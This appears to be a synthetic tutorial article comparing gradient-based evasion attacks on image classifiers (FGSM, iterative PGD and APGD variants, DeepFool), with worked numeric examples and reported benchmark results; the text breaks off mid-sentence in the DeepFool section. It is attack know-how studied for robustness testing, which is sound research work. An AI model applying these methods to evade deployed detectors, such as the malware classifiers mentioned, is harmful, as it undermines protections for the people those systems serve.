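# Gradient-based evasion attacks on image classifiers: FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA and EAD compared

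## Images, classifiers and the distance to a decision boundary

An evasion attack is a small, deliberate change to a trained classifier's input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*, and the difference between it and the original is the *perturbation*, δ. An altered image often looks the same to a person as the original. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning systems, along with poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and attacks on privacy.

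Four attacks from the mid-2010s became standard tools for finding such perturbations: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, 2014), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in one step; DeepFool (2015), which moves the image toward the nearest boundary between two labels; the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA, 2015), which alters only a few pixels; and elastic-net attacks (EAD, 2017), which keep the total change small. All four compute how the classifier's output responds to each pixel and use the result to change the image. They differ in how they measure the size of a change, and on a linear classifier this measure almost entirely determines the perturbation.

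### Images and classifiers

A classifier receives a grey-scale image as a list of d numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The handwritten digits of MNIST, a dataset used in many of the early experiments, have 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. In both cases the image is a point x in the box [0,1]^d, and a perturbation is a step from x to another point. The step must end inside the box, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, so neighbouring values are 1/255 apart.

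The classifier computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, and its label is the class with the highest logit. The *softmax* function turns the logits Z₁, …, Z_C into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Z_C))

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Neither step changes the ranking of the classes. Training lowers a loss, usually the *cross-entropy*, −ln p_y, where y is the true class. This loss is close to 0 when the classifier gives the true class a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward 0.

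Training a network adjusts its weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, while the images stay fixed. The attacks instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. This *input gradient* is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss, or a logit, changes as one pixel changes. Backpropagation, which also computes the training gradients, computes all d numbers in one backward pass through the network.

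A *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal. With two classes, the label depends only on the sign of the difference f(x) = Z₁(x) − Z₂(x). The label is class 1 where f is positive and class 2 where f is negative, and the boundary is where f is zero. If f is linear, with f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and the input gradient of f is the weight vector w at every point.

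One linear classifier, small enough to work through by hand, will serve for all four attacks. Its images have four pixels, its weights are w = (4, −2, 1, 1), and b = −0.6. The image under attack is x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Its score is

f(x) = 2.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 2,

so the label is class 1, with a softmax probability of 0.88 and, if class 1 is correct, a cross-entropy loss of 0.13. Brightening the first pixel raises the score at a rate of 4, and brightening the second lowers it at a rate of 2. To change the label, an attacker has to bring the score from 2 to below 0.

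### What the attacker knows and wants

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker assumed here has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute any input gradient. This setting is usually called *white-box*, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define it in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. The attacker can change images before they reach the trained classifier, but not the training data or the weights.

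Full knowledge of the model is a strong assumption. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute and use the result against the original. Biggio and colleagues had already tested a version of this on detectors of malicious PDF files. With a surrogate classifier trained on 100 files, evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

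An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack has to produce one chosen wrong class, for example a "3" that the classifier reads as a "7". *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, uses the terms error-generic and error-specific. Targeted attacks are generally harder because the chosen class may lie farther away than another wrong class. Running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result gives an untargeted attack, but this takes many more runs. Results for targeted attacks also depend on who picks the target and how, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random. The four-pixel example has only two classes, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same there.

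### Measuring a perturbation

Four measures of size recur throughout the literature. For a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) they are:

- **ℓ0**, the number of coordinates that change;
- **ℓ1**, the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|;
- **ℓ2**, the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²);
- **ℓ∞**, the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

ℓ1 and ℓ2 are cases of the general formula ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. ℓ0 is a norm only by courtesy. Doubling a perturbation doubles its size in the other three measures and leaves the count of changed coordinates as it was. With colour images there is a further wrinkle, because one can count coordinates or pixels. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so that a pixel with any of its three colour values altered counts once.

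The choice of distance measure determines which changes to an image count as small. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range. An ℓ0 limit of 10 lets up to ten pixels change by any amount, even from black to white, but no others. The ℓ2 distance can stay small even when many pixels change slightly. None of these perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best one.

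There is also a choice of what to optimise. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large benchmark of gradient attacks, divide the field into two families. A *fixed-budget* attack takes a limit ε and does as much damage as it can within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0,1]^d

A *minimum-norm* attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

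minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ in [0,1]^d

Biggio and colleagues preferred the fixed-budget form because a sample that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by slightly shifting the decision threshold. A sensible attacker therefore uses the whole budget to produce a confident error. The minimum-norm form is more informative for measuring a classifier, since it yields a distance for every image. *Robust accuracy* at size ε is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. It equals the share of images that start out with the right label and lie farther than ε from the boundary.

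That holds if the attack finds the true minimum. On a deep network, an attack finds a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist. The measured distances are therefore upper bounds, and a weak attack can make the robust accuracy computed from them too high.

### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier the minimum-norm problem has an exact solution. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, because f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ. To reach the boundary the attacker needs w·δ = −f(x). What matters, then, is how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score. The *dual norm* of w is that quantity for size one. In the standard definition, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) also uses,

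‖w‖* = the largest value of |w·u| over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

A perturbation of size s can therefore move the score by at most s‖w‖*, and a well-chosen one moves it by exactly that much. The smallest s that covers |f(x)| is

distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*.

The dual norm of w is the largest gain w·u that a step u of norm at most one can produce. Under an ℓ∞ limit of one, each pixel can change by up to one independently of the others. The gain is largest when every pixel moves by one in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives |w₁| + … + |w_d|, the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ1 limit of one, the pixels share a total change of one. Each unit of change to pixel i adds at most |wᵢ|, so the whole change should go to the pixel with the largest |wᵢ|, and the gain is the ℓ∞ norm of w. Under an ℓ2 limit of one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·u| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖u‖₂, caps the gain at ‖w‖₂, and a unit step in the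 direction of w reaches the cap. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

| Size measured in | Dual norm of w | Perturbation that reaches the boundary | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ = 8 | −f(x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁: every pixel moves equally far | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | ‖w‖₂ = √22 ≈ 4.69 | −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²: each pixel moves in proportion to its weight | 0.426 |
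| ℓ1 | ‖w‖∞ = 4 | −f(x) / w_k on the pixel k with the largest absolute weight, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 |

These perturbations end exactly on the boundary, and making them slightly longer changes the label. In the example, all three end points lie inside the box, so the limits on pixel values do not affect the distances.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the formula guided by the picture of a ball around x that grows until it touches the boundary. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube and first touches a plane at a corner, where all coordinates have changed by the same amount. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, so at first contact only one coordinate has changed. The ℓ2 ball is round and touches the plane at the foot of the perpendicular from x.

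For any p between 1 and ∞, let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. By a lemma in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), pixel i then moves in proportion to |wᵢ|^(q−1). As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0, and the changes to all pixels with non-zero weight approach the same size. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the change concentrates on the pixel with the largest absolute weight. The mathematics predates adversarial examples. Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997) separates two sets of points using a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm.

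ℓ0 has no dual norm and falls outside the formula. If pixels could take any value, one pixel with a non-zero weight would be enough to fool any linear classifier, however confident. Only the box makes the count meaningful, because it limits how much each pixel can contribute. In the example the ℓ0 distance is one pixel, since the first pixel has enough room between 0 and 1 to cancel the whole score by itself.

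The distances 0.25, 0.426 and 0.5 are in different units, so comparing them does not show which kind of perturbation is most dangerous. For any vector, the ℓ∞ size is at most the ℓ2 size, which is at most the ℓ1 size, and the gaps widen quickly with the number of pixels. For example, suppose a linear classifier on MNIST-sized images has 784 weights, all 1 or −1, and gives an image a score of 2. The image's distance from the boundary is 2 in ℓ1, 2/28 ≈ 0.071 in ℓ2 and 2/784 ≈ 0.0026 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ distance is smaller than the step between neighbouring values in an 8-bit image.

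Whether a perturbation changes the label depends on its direction as well as its size. Franceschi and colleagues compared the shortest ℓ2 perturbation with random noise and found that, on a linear classifier, the noise has to be larger by a factor of the order of √d to change the label with a given small probability, where d is the number of input dimensions. For an MNIST digit, √d is 28. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the weight vector w, so very little of the noise moves the image toward the boundary. An attacker can avoid needing this larger perturbation by using the input gradient to choose the direction.

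In a deep network the boundary curves and the input gradient varies from point to point, so the formula is only an approximation. Its accuracy depends on how flat the boundary is near the image. Franceschi and colleagues extended their bounds to boundaries that are approximately flat near x, replacing w with the gradient at the nearest boundary point. The resulting estimates agreed well with measurements on VGG-19, a 2014 image network. An attacker does not know the nearest boundary point in advance, so they have to start from the gradient at the image.

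### The first gradient attacks

Biggio and colleagues' algorithm uses the gradient to take a small step that lowers the classifier's score for the true class, projects the sample back if it has moved beyond the permitted distance, and repeats until the score stops falling. They demonstrated it on MNIST against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and altered an image of a "3" so that the machine classified it as a "7". They limited the ℓ1 size of the change to 19.6, or 5,000 grey levels spread over the image. The altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

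In the PDF malware experiments, the features were keyword counts, which the attacker could only increase. Even so, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack kept adding the keyword with the highest weight until its count reached the cap, then moved to the next highest. This is the ℓ1 solution from the table, with a box constraint.

Neural networks appeared much more robust in the same experiment because their output was almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent never started on many samples. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the sample towards known legitimate files, the attack succeeded in finding adversarial examples that the original search had missed.

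Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the problem in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". With changes that were hard to see, they got AlexNet, the network that had won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They posed the search as a targeted minimum-norm problem in ℓ2: find the smallest δ for which x + δ has the chosen label t and stays in the box. For a deep network the condition on the label is awkward to handle, so they replaced it with a penalty:

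minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ in [0,1]^d

The constant c sets how much weight the objective gives to a small perturbation relative to a low loss for the target class. If c is too large, the perturbation stays tiny and the label does not change. If c is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. A line search looks for the value of c that gives the smallest successful perturbation. For each value, a numerical method called box-constrained L-BFGS minimizes the objective, using the gradients of recent steps to estimate its curvature. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is approximate.

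On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a small two-layer network to zero with an average root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or an ℓ2 size of about 1.6. A lightly regularised linear classifier needed 0.062, which suggested that depth was not the cause of the vulnerability. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger than these distortions, made the digits hardly readable, but half were still classified correctly. The adversarial examples also transferred to networks trained on a separate half of the data. When the team increased the distortion to 0.1, the examples fooled those networks 22% to 50% of the time, compared with less than 3% for noise of the same size.

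The method was slow because each value of c required solving a new optimisation problem with many gradient evaluations, and the whole search had to be repeated for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it on a 2015 laptop. It took more than 4 seconds per image on a small convolutional network for MNIST, and more than 50 seconds on a larger network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. This made it hard to train on adversarial examples, one of their most attractive uses. Szegedy and colleagues had tried such training with some success on a small MNIST network, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, judged it impractical as long as each example required a separate, slow optimisation. At 50 seconds per image, a single pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would have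 taken the laptop about a month.

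## The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, depending on the sign of that pixel's gradient entry. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which made it practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

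### Deriving the step

FGSM is a fixed-budget attack: it looks for the δ of ℓ∞ size at most ε that makes the loss J(x + δ, y) largest. For a deep network this problem has no closed-form solution, so FGSM swaps the loss for its first-order approximation around the image:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the input gradient.

The first term does not depend on δ. The second is the sum g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, and because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. The solution is therefore

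δ = ε · sign(g),

and the approximate loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

This is the same dual-norm calculation as for a flat boundary, with the gradient of the loss, g, replacing the weight vector. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the general result that, to first order, an attack of size ε in any ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of g. An ℓ2 step would move each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry, but FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so a pixel with an entry of 0.001 moves as far as one with an entry of 1.

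The step can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, so implementations usually clip the result to the valid range. The clipped step is still optimal for the approximate loss, because the valid range, like the ℓ∞ limit, constrains each pixel separately. But clipping weakens the attack on images with many black or white pixels, since a black pixel whose gradient sign is negative, for example, cannot change. Clipping is optional in the software library that the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) describes, and an attack without it may succeed with invalid images. Rounding to 8-bit values matters less, and Carlini and Wagner note that at ε = 0.1 it rarely affects whether FGSM succeeds.

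### The four-pixel example

In the four-pixel classifier, with class 1 correct, the loss is J = ln(1 + exp(−f(x))) and its input gradient is −(1 − p₁)w. At the image x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), p₁ is 0.88, so

g = −0.12 × (4, −2, 1, 1) = (−0.48, 0.24, −0.12, −0.12), and δ = ε · (−1, 1, −1, −1).

FGSM darkens the first, third and fourth pixels and brightens the second. Each unit of ε lowers the score by 8, which is the ℓ1 norm of w.

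- With ε = 0.2 the image becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and the score is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The label is still class 1, and the attack fails.
- With ε = 0.3 the image becomes (0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) and the score is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. The label is now class 2.

The boundary lies at ε = 0.25, the ℓ∞ distance from the first section, but FGSM does not find this value. The user supplies ε, and the attack applies a perturbation of that full size whether the boundary is near or far. To measure a distance with FGSM, one has to search over ε, as Carlini and Wagner did. They stress that the method was designed to be fast, not to produce the smallest perturbation.

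At ε = 0.3 the first-order approximation predicts a loss of 0.13 + 0.29 = 0.42, while the true loss is 0.91. The direction is nevertheless exactly right. The loss of this classifier depends on the image only through the score, and it rises whenever the score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most, however curved the loss may be. The score is linear, and the lowest value it can reach within the limit is f(x) − ε‖w‖₁. The highest possible loss is thus

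ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − f(x))),

and FGSM attains it, provided clipping does not interfere. The argument holds for every logistic regression, the standard name for a two-class linear model with this loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell the 3s of MNIST from the 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the digits after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The perturbation was the same pattern of signs for every image of a given class, and to a person it did not look like anything to do with 3s or 7s.

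In a deep network, some entries of g change sign as the image changes, so a step computed at the starting point may move those pixels in the wrong direction. FGSM's effectiveness therefore depends on how close to linear the network is over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that it would be linear enough, because designers choose components that behave nearly linearly to make training easier. One example is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

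### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also used a linear model to explain why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose the model has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute size of m. An FGSM step moves the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = εmn. In the four-pixel example m is 2 and n is 4, which gives 2.4 at ε = 0.3, as above. The effect on the score grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With enough inputs, changes too fine for an 8-bit image to record, which should not affect a sensible classifier, can therefore shift a linear classifier's score substantially if they all line up with its weights.

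The effect, εmn, is proportional to the number of pixels n only if m stays the same as n grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m shrinks. Engineers usually draw a network's initial weights with variance 1/n, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The typical weight is then about 1/√n, and εmn becomes ε√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this square-root growth for a wide class of networks at the start of training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

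The corrected effect is still large. √n is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 518 for a 299 × 299 colour photograph, so the same ε moves the score about 18 times as far on the photograph. The effect of random noise does not grow in this way, because the contributions of its pixels mostly cancel.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, a higher loss and a shorter way to the boundary are no longer the same thing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy as

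∇J = (p_y − 1)∇Z_y + Σ pᵢ∇Zᵢ, summed over all wrong classes i.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the expression rearranges to

∇J = Σ pᵢ(∇Zᵢ − ∇Z_y).

Each bracketed term is the direction that most rapidly increases one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's. FGSM takes the sign of the average of these terms, weighted by the probability of each wrong class. A class with a low current probability contributes little to that average, even if its logit rises so steeply that its decision boundary is the nearest.

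FGSM can fail to change the label even when another perturbation of the same size would, as an example with a single-pixel image shows. The pixel is 0.5 and the true class is A. The logit of class B is 1 below that of A and gains on it by 2 per unit of brightening, so the boundary with B is 0.5 away. The logit of class C is 4 below that of A and gains on it by 20 per unit of darkening, so the boundary with C is only 0.2 away. The loss gradient weights these rates by the class probabilities, and B is e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as C. The gradient is therefore proportional to 20 × 2 − 1 × 20 = 20, which is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel. At ε = 0.3, this leaves B's logit 0.4 below A's, and the label does not change. Darkening the pixel by 0.3 would have put C's logit 2 above A's.

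The targeted form of FGSM avoids this mistake by going downhill on the loss for a chosen class t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

When the classifier is confident in the true class, this step follows almost exactly the direction that raises the score of t relative to that of the true class. With C as the target, the step darkens the pixel and the attack succeeds. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, suggest targeting either the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability or a random class.

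A single step often fails to reach a particular target class on a deep network. Even when Carlini and Wagner allowed any step size ε, FGSM reached a randomly chosen target for only 42% of MNIST digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs, where the network distinguishes 1,000 classes.

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues had full access to the model and applied the untargeted form of FGSM to test images, using one fixed ε per dataset. In a maxout network, one of the strong image classifiers of the time, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

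| Test images | Model | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network mislabelled fewer than 1% of MNIST digits without an attack. In the best-known demonstration of FGSM, a step with ε = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, gave to a photograph of a panda, though the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

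The values of ε in these experiments are not comparable. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 grey levels, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that the digits are almost binary, with each pixel recording either ink or no ink. After a change of 0.25, an ink pixel is still at about 0.75 or more and a blank one at about 0.25 or less, so a person can read the digit, and rounding every pixel to black or white would restore it. The 0.007 in the panda example corresponds to a single grey level after GoogLeNet rescales its input. Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

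The MNIST figures show that a classifier fails where a simple threshold would have worked, and the panda example shows that one photograph can be mislabelled after an invisible change. Neither gives an error rate for invisible changes to photographs in general. Kurakin and colleagues measured this two years later on Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. FGSM produced an error rate of 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 grey levels, so about a third of the photographs kept their correct label even when the perturbation was plainly visible.

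### Repeated steps: BIM and PGD

The remedy for a gradient that goes out of date is to compute it again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which breaks the step into many small ones. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_k, y))).

The clipping operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for an ε of 16 grey levels. They chose this number by rule of thumb so that the image could reach the edge of the permitted range without the experiments requiring too much computation.

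On a linear classifier, repeating the step gains nothing over a single larger step. In the four-pixel example, three steps of 0.1 take the score from 2 to 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, which is where one step of 0.3 ends. On Inception v3, tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, BIM did more damage than the single step at every limit below 48 grey levels. The single step halved accuracy at the smallest limit, 2 grey levels, and did almost no further damage up to 32. Beyond that, accuracy fell mainly because the perturbation was destroying the picture. A version of BIM aimed at the least likely class fooled the network on more than 99% of images, often causing gross errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

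In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) recognised BIM as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the nearest permitted point. For an ℓ∞ limit, this projection is the same as BIM's clipping. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues added a random start, so the first gradient is taken at a random point in the box around the image, and they repeated the attack from several such starts. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01, and on CIFAR-10 a limit of 8 grey levels with 7 steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the attack has room to change direction.

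Since the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima. PGD became the usual test of a defence.

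The conjecture is about how high the loss gets, however, while an attacker needs to change the label. PGD has the same difficulty with several classes as FGSM. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and attacked each from two random starts. PGD succeeded on 96% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed, and on 92% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. Their fix is to run PGD once for each wrong class t, increasing Z_t − Z_y instead of the cross-entropy. On a linear model, this always finds an adversarial example if the box contains one. It is not guaranteed to do so on deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues could construct cases where ordinary PGD does better.

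### Automatic step sizes: APGD

PGD also leaves the user to pick a step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step the loss levelled off after a few iterations, at a height that depended on the choice, so running the attack for longer did not make up for a bad one. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) needs only a number of iterations N and adjusts the step η as it goes:

1. Begin with η = 2ε, the full width of the permitted box.
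2. In each iteration, make an ordinary PGD step from x_k to a candidate z. Then move to x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}) and project. The last term, called momentum, continues part of the previous move.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At set checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither η nor the highest loss has changed since then. After halving, go back to the recorded point and continue from there.

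The checkpoints fall after 22%, 41%, 57% and 70% of the N iterations and then at shorter intervals. The large early steps explore the whole box, and the small later ones refine the best point. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, given equal numbers of iterations, on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with uninformative gradients, on which an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

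A better step size does not help if the gradient is zero. When p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every entry of the cross-entropy gradient and its sign becomes zero, so FGSM and PGD steps do not change the image. Multiplying all logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes no predicted label or decision boundary. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where PGD was ineffective against the original model but found many more adversarial examples after they divided the logits by a constant. They therefore gave APGD a second loss, the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true one, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that a constant factor cancels out. APGD with each of the two losses provides two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, their standard test for defences.

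### Single-step attacks today

FGSM is now used mainly as a baseline that takes little compute. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) describes it as a common baseline for robustness. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, uses it as the one-step baseline alongside six more elaborate attacks, with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 32/255.

FGSM may also be more than a baseline in transfer attacks, where the attacker has the gradients of a substitute model but not the target's. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples for one Inception network and tested them on others, with pixel changes limited to 16 grey levels. Of the examples that fooled the first network, 47% to 59% also fooled another for FGSM, compared with 30% to 46% for BIM and 9% to 15% for BIM's least-likely-class version. They suggested that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely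 to one network's parameters. Part of the gap arose because the comparison counted only examples that fooled the first network, and FGSM fooled it less often. Across all altered images, the error rates on the other networks were 45% to 55% for FGSM and 40% to 51% for BIM.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) presents this trade-off between strength on the known model and transfer to others as the usual pattern, and recent measurements show it too. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial versions of 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with a limit of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and the iterated version on 99.6%. But FGSM did better on each of twelve other models, five of them with defences, averaging about 29% compared with about 22% for the iterated version.

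That advantage holds only against simply repeating the FGSM step. The momentum method MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients, each scaled to an ℓ1 norm of 1, and steps along the sign of the total, which steadies the direction. In the same benchmark, it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images and the other twelve models on about 33%. OPS, a recent attack that combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image, fooled those twelve models on an average of about 90% of images.

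## DeepFool

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, meaning that it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, whereas FGSM uses a perturbation size chosen by the user. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it, mainly for the ℓ2 norm, because they had no method accurate and fast enough to measure and compare the robustness of large networks. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the boundary predicted by this linear model, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

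### From a flat boundary to a curved one

On a linear classifier with two classes, the step is the perpendicular projection onto the boundary from the first section:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the four-pixel example, f(x) = 2 and ‖w‖₂² = 22, so one step gives δ = (−0.364, 0.182, −0.091, −0.091). The image becomes (0.236, 0.582, 0.409, 0.409) and its score is exactly 0. The perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.426, the minimum needed to reach the boundary, and an ℓ1 size of 0.727. FGSM reaches the boundary by changing every pixel by 0.25, so its largest change is smaller than DeepFool's 0.364, but its ℓ2 size is larger, at 0.5.

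The two classes tie on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. In the example, this changes the score to −0.04 and the label to class 2, and increases the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.435.

For a curved boundary, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point xᵢ and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

until f changes sign. The perturbation is the sum of the steps, stretched by 2%. With a single pixel, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, x − f(x)/f′(x). With many pixels, the linear approximation is zero on a whole plane of points, and the step goes to the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that specialists in optimisation already knew this version of Newton's method as the normal flow method.

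A two-pixel classifier with a curved boundary illustrates DeepFool's iteration. Let f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂² − 0.4, with gradient (1, 4x₂), and let the starting image be (0.5, 0.5).

| Point | Score | Gradient | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | (1, 2) | (−0.12, −0.24) |
| (0.38, 0.26) | 0.115 | (1, 1.04) | (−0.055, −0.058) |
| (0.325, 0.202) | 0.007 | | |

The score that remains after each step is twice the square of the change in x₂, so it shrinks very quickly as the steps get shorter. The steps alone never bring it to zero, because this f curves upward and lies above its linear approximation. The 2% stretch, applied after the second step, brings the score to −0.002 and changes the label. The final perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.352.

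### Choosing among several classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool has to decide which boundary to head for. Let y be the label of the original image. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the gap between the two logits and the gradient of that gap,

f′_k = Z_k(xᵢ) − Z_y(xᵢ) and w′_k = ∇Z_k(xᵢ) − ∇Z_y(xᵢ),

and chooses the class with the smallest |f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖₂. This ratio is the distance to the boundary with class k if both logits are linear. The step is then

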